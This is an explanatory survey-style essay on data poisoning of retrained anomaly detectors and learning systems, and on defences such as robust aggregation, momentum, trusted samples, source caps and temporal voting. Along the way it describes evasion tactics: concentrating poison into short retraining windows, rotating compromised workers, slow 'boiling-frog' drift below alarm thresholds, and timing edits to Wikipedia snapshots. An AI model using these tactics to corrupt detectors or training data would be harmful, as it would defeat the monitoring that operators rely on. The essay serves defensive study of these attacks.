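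Some workers may be malicious, so many systems combine the gradients with a median or another robust rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this is not enough. Their theorem covers every rule whose result stays the same when the workers' messages are shuffled within each round. Any rule that looks only at the current round's messages is of this kind, because it cannot use the fact that the same worker sent a particular message last week. For every such rule, there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least the order of

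εσ²/μ,

where ε is the share of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. More rounds do not reduce this error, and it grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

A model with one parameter shows why. At a distance x from the best value, the honest gradients average μx. If the attackers bias the combined gradient by β in every round, the model settles at x = β/μ, where the two cancel. Ten per cent poison can bias the median of normal gradients by 0.14 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1, the model settles 0.14 from the best value when μ is 1 and 14 away when μ is 0.01. If μ is 0, the loss is flat and nothing pulls the model back, so it drifts for as long as training lasts. When μ is positive, the excess loss at the settling point is β²/(2μ). If the operator knows only the variance of the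 gradients, β can be of order σ√ε, which gives the theorem's bound of order εσ²/μ.

The bias can arise without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. Even with no malicious workers, the model learned only the two most common classes under median-based rules and stopped at 75% accuracy. Gradients from the rarer classes looked like outliers in every round, so the rules ignored them.

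### How momentum exposes a repeated push

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum. In every round, the worker computes

new average = α × new gradient + (1 − α) × old average,

which covers roughly the last 1/α rounds. Honest noise differs from round to round and mostly cancels, so the variance of the honest averages falls by a factor of about α. A push that always goes the same way does not cancel.

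If honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 and α is 0.01, their averages have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Attackers who push by 1 in every round would blend in with single gradients, but their averages would be about ten standard deviations from the honest mean. To stay hidden, they have to reduce their push to about 0.1. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the attackers' remaining influence goes to zero if α shrinks suitably as training gets longer. In their experiments on a standard set of small photographs, with 25 workers, usually including 5 malicious ones, momentum generally improved all five robust rules they tested.

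Momentum works only if the same workers stay malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the malicious workers can change from round to round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes such an attack on three workers, only one of which is malicious at any time. A worker's average still contains the poison for about 1/α rounds after the worker turns honest again. The attack therefore switches to another worker every 1/(3α) rounds, or about every 33 rounds when α is 0.01, so that no worker has time to recover.

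### Learning which sources to trust

If the sources are fixed, an operator can do better than the one-round bound. Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Online Robust Mean Estimation*, studied n sensors that report every round, a fraction ε of which are corrupt throughout. The algorithm must estimate each round's mean before it sees later reports. The true mean may differ in every round, so the result does not require the distribution of honest data to stay the same.

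Kane and colleagues measure total error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors across rounds. If an operator applies a robust estimator to each round separately, with an error of δ each time, the total error after T rounds is δ√T. Their algorithm instead gives each sensor a weight and lowers it when the sensor's reports so far, taken together, look suspicious. This keeps the total error at most of order δ log T. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and the natural logarithm of T is about 9.2, though this comparison leaves out constant factors.

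The proof relies on the filter removing at least as much weight from corrupt sensors as from honest ones, which limits the total it removes to a small multiple of ε. A corrupt sensor that causes errors loses weight, so it has less influence in later rounds. Kane and colleagues also show that the dependence on T can disappear when the rounds are independent, but the method needs a number of sensors that grows exponentially with the amount of data each one reports.

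A detector on an open network can rarely use these results. An attacker who rents new machines or forges addresses can appear as a new source every week, leaving the detector no history to judge it by. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which is feasible in a company's own data centre but not for visitors to a public website.

### Poison concentrated in one round

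If the detector refits a median from new data each time and poison exceeds the assumed share in one round, the error rises in that round and falls back in the next. If the share is usually 10% but reaches 20% for one week, the maximum bias goes from 0.14 to 0.32 and back to 0.14. The median recovers even from a week in which poison makes up more than half of the data, although an intruder may succeed during that week.

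An attacker with a fixed supply of poison can exploit short rounds. Suppose a detector receives 9,500 honest points a week and an attacker can add 500. If the detector retrains weekly, poison makes up 5% of the data and biases the median by at most 0.07. If it retrains daily, the attacker can add all 500 points on one day, alongside about 1,360 honest ones. Poison then makes up 27% of that day's data, the median moves by up to 0.48, and the upper limit rises to about 5.5. The intrusion at 5, which the weekly detector would have flagged, gets through the next day.

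The same problem arises if the operator knows only a limit on the total corruption. Yao and Sundaram let the adversary corrupt up to a given share of all the points so far. If that share is 5%, an adversary who corrupts none of the first 900 points can corrupt 50 of the next 100. A detector that uses all the data is safe against this, but one that uses only the latest 100 points is not.

The boiling-frog attacks on network traffic also broke the limit on the poison share, because the chaff grew every week.

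### A median that discards distant points

A detector that filters its own retraining data discards some honest points, which violates the condition that it keep all of them. When the detector is a ball around the mean, filtering makes a lasting bound possible because it limits how far each poisoned point can shift the center. A median already limits that shift, so the same filter discards honest data without providing this benefit.

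Suppose that each round the detector keeps only the points within r of its current centre c and takes their median as the new centre. Honest points follow a standard normal distribution. The attacker supplies a share ε of the arriving points and places them just below c + r, so the detector keeps them all.

The centre comes to rest when equal numbers of accepted points lie on either side of it. Below it are the honest points between c − r and c. Above it are the honest points between c and c + r, and all the poison:

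(1 − ε)[Φ(c) − Φ(c − r)] = (1 − ε)[Φ(c + r) − Φ(c)] + ε.

Rearranging gives

2Φ(c) − Φ(c − r) − Φ(c + r) = ε/(1 − ε).

If r is very large, Φ(c − r) is 0 and Φ(c + r) is 1, and the equation reduces to the one for the ordinary median. The table gives the resting points for several ranges, in standard deviations.

| Points the detector keeps | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison | Centre runs away above |
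|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 50% |
| Within 3 of the centre | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Within 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 36% |
| Within 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | Never rests | 17% |

A filter at 3 does almost no harm, because few honest points lie beyond it. A filter at 1 nearly triples the error at 10% poison. It also lowers the median's breakdown point, the share of poison at which the median fails completely, from 50% to 17%, which an operator relying on the 50% figure would not expect.

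This happens because the filter moves with the centre. While the centre is at 0, the filter removes equal numbers of honest points from both sides, and the first round of poison moves the median by the usual 0.14. Once the centre has moved up, the filter removes more honest points from below than from above, and those lower points would have limited the median's rise. The table shows the centre over successive rounds for a filter at 1.

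| Round | Centre with 10% poison | Centre with 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 2.93 |

With 10% poison, the steps shrink and the centre approaches 0.38. With 20%, they shrink at first and then grow again. For r = 1, the left side of the equation peaks at 0.207, when the centre is at about 1.1. With 20% poison it would have to reach 0.25 for the centre to stop moving, so the centre never settles. In round 12, poison makes up more than half of the accepted points, and from then on the centre moves by one standard deviation every round.

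The damage can also continue after the attacker reduces the share of poison. Once the centre has passed about 2.0, so few honest points remain within the filter's range that 10% poison can keep the centre moving. An attacker could therefore supply 20% poison for twelve rounds and then drop to 10%. An unfiltered median would return to within 0.14 of the honest centre as soon as the share fell to 10%.

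The operator can avoid this by moving distant points to the edge of the range instead of deleting them. A point at −3 then moves to the lower edge and still counts as below the median, so the resting point with 10% poison is 0.14 again, and the centre does not diverge at any poison share below 50%. Karimireddy and colleagues use a similar idea, centred clipping, to combine gradients. Their method moves any message that is too far from the previous round's result closer to it, then averages all the messages. In the one-dimensional example with 10% poison, an average clipped at 1 rests at 0.16, compared with 0.38 for the self-filtered median.

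Filtering can damage the estimate of spread even when the data contains no poison. Suppose the detector keeps points within one estimated standard deviation of the centre and then re-estimates the spread from those points with the rescaled MAD. The kept points are less spread out than the full data, so the estimate falls from 1 to 0.66. Repeating the process with the narrower range gives 0.46, then 0.33. The range shrinks towards zero, and the detector eventually flags nearly everything.

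### Poison confined to a fixed range

A bound can also last when the estimate is updated continually and never recomputed from scratch, provided the set of points the attacker can choose from doesn't change. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who sees the model after every update and uses it to choose the next poisoned point. Each arriving point is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, and the attacker must choose the poisoned points from an allowed set. That set might reflect how the system rescales its inputs, or the attacker's wish to get past an outlier filter.

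Bose and colleagues bound the model's average loss over an unlimited number of updates. Write θ for the current model, θ′ for the model after one more update and ℓ(θ) for the loss the attacker wants to increase. For any function λ of the model, the long-run average loss is at most the largest value of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all models θ and all allowed poisoned points, where E denotes the average over the random arrivals. One can think of λ as a store of damage that the attacker builds up in some rounds and spends in others. Over a long run, the gains and losses in the store cancel, so only the loss itself remains in the average. The bound therefore covers patient strategies, even though it looks only one update ahead. The difficulty lies in finding a λ that makes it small.

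Suppose a detector tracks a running mean by moving its centre 1% of the way to each new point. Honest points are standard normal, 10% of arrivals are poison, and the attacker must stay within 3 of the honest centre. Taking λ proportional to θ² bounds the average squared error at 0.106, or a root-mean-square error of 0.33. An attacker who sends 3 every time reaches 0.31, so no reactive strategy can do more than slightly better. As the steps get smaller, both figures approach 0.30, the share of poison times its distance from the honest centre.

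In this example the allowed range surrounds the honest centre. If it surrounded the detector's own centre, as in self-filtered retraining, the limit for very small steps would be 0.33, which Kloft and Laskov's formula gives for a radius of 3.

Bose and colleagues computed such guarantees for linear classifiers of images, with 1% to 5% poison. They chose the learning rate and other settings on some pairs of classes and tested them on others, such as handwritten 1s and 7s. Three kinds of attack always did less damage than the guarantee allowed. They also applied the method to a simple model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers, and found that badly chosen settings left it open to attack. They leave deep networks to future work.

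A low average loss over time offers limited protection against a targeted attack. An intruder may need the detector to fail for only an hour, and the detector can fail badly for that hour and still have a low average loss over a year.

### Honest change that looks like poison

Operators retrain because real traffic changes. A median refitted each week on all the latest data tracks these changes fairly well. Each fit is within b(ε) of the centre of that week's honest data, so its error is at most b(ε) plus however far the centre has moved since. If traffic drifts by 0.05 standard deviations a week and 10% of the data is poison, the error is at most about 0.19 standard deviations, and this bound does not grow from week to week.

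When traffic drifts, the operator no longer has a fixed reference. Suppose a fifth of this week's points lie around 2, where there used to be few. They may come from a new, legitimate service or from an attacker. The median of all the traffic is 0.32 in both cases, which is the correct median of honest traffic if the service is legitimate but is wrong by 0.32 if the points are poison. The training data are identical, so no estimator can distinguish the two cases. Without drift, the operator could compare the data with last year's and conclude that the new points were poison, but drift makes that comparison inconclusive.

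A clean starting point becomes less useful in the same way. Suppose the operator knows that the centre was exactly 0 on the first day and that honest traffic can move it by at most 0.01 a week. For the first 14 weeks, using 0 as the estimate gives a better guarantee than taking the median of data with 10% poison. After that, the honest centre may have moved by more than 0.14, and the operator is better off with the median.

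Filters make the dilemma worse because they can reject a sudden but legitimate change in the data while letting through an attacker who poisons it gradually, as with the ball-shaped detector. *Online Robust and Adaptive Learning from Data Streams* (2020) treats this as a trade-off between robustness to outliers and adaptivity to change, and proposes an algorithm that drops any point that would cause too large an update.

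### Continual learning under poisoning

Hu and Duan (2026) formalize the problem in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of tasks, each with its own data, and loses access to the old data. In the methods they study, each new model is a compromise between the previous model and the best fit to the latest task. The operator chooses how much weight the previous model gets.

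Their proof uses the simplest possible case, in which every task provides one noisy reading of the same unknown number. The attacker adds a constant Δ to every reading. If the previous estimate gets weight c and the new reading gets 1 − c, the average error m changes according to

new m − Δ = c × (old m − Δ).

The distance between the error and Δ shrinks by a factor of c in every round. If the weights make the effect of the starting error fade to zero, the error converges to Δ. Otherwise, the model never learns the right answer, even without an attack. No choice of weights avoids both problems. Hu and Duan call this an identifiability crisis, because the poison has the same statistical form as a real shift in the task.

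This attacker is stronger than most in earlier sections because it poisons every reading and is limited only in the size of the change. A median would not help either, because all the readings move together. Hu and Duan distinguish attacks by how many tasks they affect, how large they are and whether they shift the data on average.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Average shift | Result |
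|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | No guarantee that the error vanishes |
| A constant share | Grows at least as fast as the number of tasks | With or without | No guarantee that the error vanishes |
| A fixed number | No limit | With or without | Error vanishes with a suitable defence |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Error vanishes |

Poison that does not shift the average acts like extra noise. It slows learning, but its effects cancel out in the long run as long as it does not grow too fast. A small shift that is always in the same direction does lasting harm, as it did with the gradients.

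When the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, the operator can look for unusually large updates, but a large update may mean either that the latest task is poisoned or that a clean task is correcting a model corrupted by earlier poison. Hu and Duan's defence compares two successive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the result is far above its recent average, the system discards both tasks and returns to the model it had before them. For linear models with K poisoned tasks out of T, the remaining error is at most of order K²/T, so twice as many poisoned tasks require four times as many tasks overall to reach the same bound.

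Hu and Duan tested this on two sets of photographs. They divided each set into 100 tasks and poisoned 10 of them at random. The defence detected every attack. On one set, the model's accuracy stayed fairly steady under attack even without the defence, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have had little warning. The defence cannot work when nearly every task is poisoned, because it would discard nearly everything.

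When attacks were rare, a method that stores old examples and mixes them into later training held up better than a standard method without storage, because the stored examples were clean. Under frequent attacks, it did much worse than methods that keep each new model close to the previous one. Hu and Duan attribute this to the lack of that constraint, which made it easier for the attacker to target the features the model was most sensitive to.

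### Drift and poison together

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, allow for both drift and poison, motivated in part by anomaly detection. Their detector updates its estimate after every point and caps the size of each update. The attacker sees everything up to the present and chooses which points to corrupt.

They prove that the average error goes to zero as the number of points in the stream, T, grows, provided that the total drift grows more slowly than T^(1/3) and the number of corrupted points more slowly than T^(1/4). For a million points, these powers are 100 and about 32. The powers describe growth rates, not exact limits, but the guarantee is far from covering a constant share of poison, since even 1% of a million points is 10,000.

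The update size has to be a compromise too. On stable data, shrinking updates in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of points so far, works best, but the detector then becomes too slow to follow drift. Constant-size updates follow drift well but never average out the noise. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy show that a detector facing both drift and noise needs an update size in between, which depends on the length of the stream.

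Their proof may account for part of the gap, but a better algorithm could not close it completely. They prove that, even without drift, an attacker who corrupts Λ points can force a total error of order ΛD, where D is the width of the range in which the true value may lie. For example, the attacker can corrupt the first Λ points. Until the first uncorrupted point arrives, the detector has no information about the true value and can be wrong by at least D/2 each time. If the attacker controls a constant share ε of the stream, the average error is at least of order εD, however long the detector runs.

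## What information from outside the training data adds

The same poisoned training set can come from two different clean distributions. To tell them apart, the operator needs information that the attacker could not write, such as a few hundred points of known origin or a record of when each point arrived.

### How many clean points reveal a shift of 0.14

Suppose the operator has a small sample that certainly comes from honest traffic. In the one-dimensional example, 10% poison moves the median of a large training set from 0 to 0.14. To check for this, the operator compares that median with the average of the clean sample, which has a standard error of 1/√n for n points. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and notices a real shift 80% of the time needs the shift to equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. For a shift of s, that takes

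n = (2.80/s)²

clean points.

| Poison share | Largest shift of the median | Clean points needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0127 | about 49,000 |
| 5% | 0.066 | about 1,800 |
| 10% | 0.140 | about 400 |
| 20% | 0.319 | about 80 |

The inflated spread is easier to notice than the shift. If honest data are normal, about 200 clean points are enough to tell the poisoned estimate of the spread, 1.145, from the true value of 1. With 100 measurements per point, an operator who doesn't know the direction of the shift needs about 2,000 points to notice a shift of 0.14.

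A clean sample of 400 can also replace the training data. Its average has a standard error of 0.05, whatever the attacker does, so it is usually closer to the honest centre than a median that poison has moved by 0.14. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, prove a general version for data in which each point has its own known chance of being corrupt. The best achievable squared error for a single measurement is of the order of the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

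1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of points whose chance of being corrupt is at most t. For 400 clean points alone this gives 0.0025. Adding 10,000 points with a 10% chance of corruption raises it to 0.0101, so the operator loses little by discarding them. The two options break even at about 100 clean points, ignoring constant factors.

Untrusted data become more valuable as the number of measurements per point grows, because an average of verified points alone then has more coordinates to get right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers training sets in which most points may be bad. The bad points can make several answers look equally plausible, but a small verified sample is then enough to identify the right one. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of verified points needed for this need not depend on the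 number of measurements. If a share α of the untrusted data is clean, log²(1/α)/δ⁴ verified points suffice for an error of at most δ, up to a constant factor. The method is far from practical because the amount of untrusted data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the list of candidate answers, which grows exponentially with 1/δ².

### Verifying points and repairing models

An operator without a clean sample can build one by checking ordinary traffic. If 90% of it is honest, collecting 400 honest points takes about 445 checks. Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, prove that choosing cleverly which points to check cannot reduce the number of checks needed to estimate a single proportion by more than a constant factor. It does help with some other questions, such as whether honest data match a known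 distribution over many categories. An operator with enough unchecked data can test this with a number of checks that does not grow with the number of categories.

The check has to establish where a point came from, because its content may look as innocent as the spammer's harmless mail about watches.

For image classifiers, a small trusted set can help remove a backdoor. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) retrain a suspect model to make its internal workings as different as possible from those of a frozen copy, while keeping its accuracy on the trusted images. This countered all six published attacks they tried and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. It required trusted images equal to 1% of the training set (about 500 images) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 2.5% (about 32,000) for the much larger ImageNet. Backdoors made with more poison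 were harder to remove but easier to detect. An attacker who could alter the model's parameters directly largely escaped this trade-off, so the defence suits an operator who trains the model and distrusts only the data.

### A reference sample ages

A clean sample becomes less useful as honest traffic drifts, just as a known starting point does. Suppose again that the honest centre moves by 0.01 a week and nobody attacks. The false alarm rate of the test with 400 points starts at 5% and rises to 17% after five weeks, 52% after ten and 80% after 14. That last figure is also the chance that the test would have caught the attack when the sample was new.

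The operator can allow for drift by ignoring any shift small enough for drift to explain. After ten weeks, that means ignoring anything up to 0.10, and detecting the remaining 0.04 takes about 3,900 clean points. After 14 weeks, drift could explain the whole shift, so no sample size is enough.

The only remedy is to keep collecting new points. At a minute per check, 400 points take almost seven hours, which an operator might manage every month but perhaps not for every detector every week. The new points must also represent ordinary users. If the operator records them on test machines whose traffic differs from everyone else's by 0.14, the comparison will falsely indicate an attack.

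### Limits on each source

An operator cannot determine an upper limit on the contamination share ε from the training data, but can impose one by capping the number of points accepted from each address. Suppose honest users supply 9,500 points a week and the cap is 10 per address. An attacker with 50 addresses can then add at most 500 points, or 5% of the total, and can move the median by at most 0.07.

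Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends capping the number of examples per user, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. The recommendation is based on attacks on Gmail, in which spammers reported large amounts of their own spam as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to accept it. At least four large attempts took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

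A cap also makes busy honest sources count for less than their real share of the traffic, so the detector may start to flag them. A cap on points doesn't help on a network like Abilene, where every training point sums traffic from all sources.

The cap also gives attackers a reason to acquire more identities. With 500 addresses instead of 50, the same attacker supplies 34% of the data and can move the median by 0.72. Bursztein blames the wide use of rate limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

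In a Sybil attack, one attacker uses many false identities. This is a particular concern in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only updates. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that servers weight participants by their number or by the amount of data they declare, so each extra identity gives the attacker more influence. It proposes a registry that excludes participants without an approved identity. This may work for a group of hospitals that know one another, but not for a public website.

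*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a weaker measure, which limits how many newcomers may join in each round. This slows an attacker down but does not limit how many false identities they can eventually add. If a system with 1,000 honest participants admits ten newcomers a week and the attacker takes every place, false identities make up more than a tenth of participants after 12 weeks.

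### Honest sources under an attacker's control

Registration does not protect against an intruder who breaks into an approved source, but the operator can limit the damage by keeping each source's data separate.

If ten offices each supply 1,000 points and an intruder controls one office, merging the data produces a set that is 10% poison. That poison can move the median by 0.14, however much data the offices send. The operator can instead average each office's data and take the median of the ten averages. Honest averages vary by only 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, so one bad average can move their median by roughly 0.14 × 0.03, or 0.004. A much more extreme bad average would not move the median any further.

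*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves a much more general result for models that learn from labelled examples. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources, a suitable method approaches the best possible error as each source supplies more data. The paper also proves that merging all the data and then training robustly cannot achieve this. Adding more sources of the same size need not help. In the example, if every source supplied a single point, the averages would be the points themselves and the shift would be 0.14 again.

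The result assumes that honest sources resemble one another. If the true centres of the honest offices differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bad office can move the median by about 0.07, and longer records from each office do not reduce that shift. The protection disappears if the intruder controls a tenth of the computers in every office instead of all the computers in one, because every office's average then contains the same poison and no honest office is left for comparison.

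### Earliness and duration

An operator who cannot limit the amount of poison may still be able to limit the time over which it arrives. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) let the attacker add or remove any number of points, but not choose the dates on which they enter the record. They measure an attack by its *earliness*, the time from the first poisoned point to the end of data collection, and its *duration*, the time from the first poisoned point to the last. If an attacker poisons data from March to May and the operator collects data until December, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three, counting the first and last months.

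Their defence, temporal aggregation, works like the vote over separate parts of the data, but divides the data by date.

1. At the end of each period, the operator trains one new model on the latest n periods.
2. The latest k models vote on each input, and the majority decides.

An attack that began τ periods ago can affect only the latest τ models. An attack that lasted τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models, because each period's data go into n models. Suppose 24 models, each trained on a single month, vote 20 to 4 to flag an intrusion. Changing seven votes would still leave a 13 to 11 majority, so no attack that lasted seven months or less could have reversed the decision, however much poison it used. In an earlier example, an attacker got an intrusion past the daily detector by inserting 500 points in one day. If models each trained on a single day voted instead, the same burst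 would change at most one vote.

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. Models trained only on headlines from earlier months assigned each headline to one of 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the correct predictions came with a guarantee against attacks that had started as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. The researchers calculated these guarantees on data they assumed to be clean and did not test actual attacks. The task was also hard, as a single model trained on the latest month classified only 54.09% of headlines correctly.

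Training takes little extra computation, since the operator trains one model per period anyway and keeps the old ones. The bigger drawback is slow adaptation. Training on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month lowered accuracy on world news headlines from 59% to 26%, although it raised accuracy on travel headlines from 52% to 62%. In a traffic detector with 24 monthly models, most models would have no training data on a new legitimate service for about a year, and the vote would flag it throughout.

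The guarantee also does not cover slow-drift poisoning. Temporal aggregation forces an attacker to keep going for more than a year, but one who does can influence over half of the 24 models.

### Dates that attackers can get around

A date is useful only if the content stays the same afterwards. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the pictures while the listing keeps its old date. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, puts the cost of an effective attack like this at $60 for one such dataset and about $1,000 in many other cases. The guidance recommends storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the content, so that users can discard anything that has changed.

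Attackers can also exploit a known schedule. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month, and an attacker can add false text just before a snapshot so that other editors don't correct it in time. By one estimate, this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The guidance suggests capturing pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Both measures force the attacker to control the data for longer, which in Wang and Feizi's terms raises the duration that an attack needs.

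In later work, Hu and Duan count poisoned tasks wherever they fall in the sequence, so ten scattered over 100 count as ten, but their duration in Wang and Feizi's sense could be almost 100. The vote can also withstand scattered poison if the poison reaches few enough models. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found that wrong labels in the middle of training generally had little effect, while those at the end or throughout did more damage. An attacker with limited time would therefore do best to strike just before the operator releases the model, but such an attack has a short earliness, which a vote over older models handles best.

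### Comparing each model with a much older one

Bursztein recommends comparing each new model with the previous one before deployment, for example by running both on the same traffic. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) automates a similar check. The system saves the model before each task, measures how much training changes it and restores the saved version if the change looks too large. This can catch one badly poisoned task, but it can miss slow-drift poisoning, which keeps every change small.

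The robust detector shows how much the choice of reference matters. With 10,000 training points a week, the difference between its upper limits in two weeks has a standard deviation of 0.05 from chance alone, so an operator who wants few false alarms has to tolerate differences of about 0.16. Suppose honest traffic can also move the limit by up to 0.01 a week. An attacker with enough poison to raise the limit from 3 to 5 then faces the following delays.

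| Model used for comparison | Change the operator tolerates | Shortest time to move the limit from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's | 0.17 | 12 weeks |
| The one from ten weeks ago | 0.26 | 77 weeks |
| A fixed model from before the attack | 0.16, plus 0.01 for each week since | 184 weeks |

If the reference model is updated along with the detector, the attacker can start shifting the detector again from each new reference, so at least one old model has to stay fixed. Comparing the detector with last week's model is still useful because it catches sudden changes soonest.

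The fixed model limits an attacker to roughly the pace of legitimate change, so the operator has to know that pace. If legitimate traffic can move the limit by 0.05 a week, the attack takes 37 weeks instead of 184. The operator also has to investigate each large difference from the fixed model, since legitimate change may have caused it. A fresh clean sample can show whether it did, and the comparison with the fixed model shows when a sample is worth collecting.

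*AI Data Security* offers a simpler rule, that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. That may be true of most incidents, but boiling-frog attacks, which shift the data gradually, depend on operators making this assumption.

Comparisons on ordinary traffic also miss targeted poisoning. Bursztein suggests a "golden dataset" of normal examples and known attacks that every new model must classify correctly before it is deployed. If the dataset includes the intrusion at 5, a detector whose limit has risen to 6 will miss it and fail the test. The dataset does not protect against intrusions that nobody thought to include.

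Checks on the finished model may come too late. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* argues that a robot's poisoned model may cause harm before anyone diagnoses it. The paper favours comparing new data with a trusted reference model before training, though its own attack was designed to pass such a check.

### Gradual drift in simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how fast sensor readings must drift for a monitor to detect the change. For each of four simulated walking or running robots, a neural network learned to predict the next readings, and unusually large prediction errors triggered an alarm. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a drift to the velocity readings for up to 700 more. The three types of alarm were based on the average error, the variance of the errors, or whether errors exceeded a high percentile of their normal range.

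Steadily growing drift had to exceed a sharp threshold rate before it raised an alarm almost every time, and below that rate it almost never did. For the robot HalfCheetah, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on how sensitive the alarm was. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but did not lower the threshold, because the alarm measured errors relative to their normal variation.

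None of the alarms detected sine-wave drift, even at the largest size tested, 0.5. Hong explains that the upward and downward deviations cancel. That seems incomplete, because the monitor used squared errors, which cannot cancel. The wave may have been harder to detect than steady drift partly because it stays small. At a setting of 0.01, steady drift reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the wave never exceeds 0.01. The zero detection rate is also hard to reconcile with the results for the robot Walker2d, where alarms went off in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. The finding is a reason for caution about monitors that rely on prediction errors, but it doesn't show that all periodic drift is invisible to them.

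Some drifts made Hopper, a one-legged robot, fall before any alarm could detect them. At a drift of 0.05 per step, the robot fell after 25 steps on average, but the alarm needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper was already unstable, and even with almost no drift it fell in about half of the runs. Hong concludes that fragile systems need external monitoring. More sensitive alarms were not a general solution, because CUSUM, a standard statistical test for gradual change, gave false alarms more than 95% of the time.

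Hong's drift followed a fixed formula, and the prediction networks did not retrain on it, so the study measures detection rather than poisoning. It also had no attacker who watched the alarms and adjusted the pace of the drift. Such an attacker could stay just below the threshold, and a detector that retrained on those readings might come to treat them as normal.
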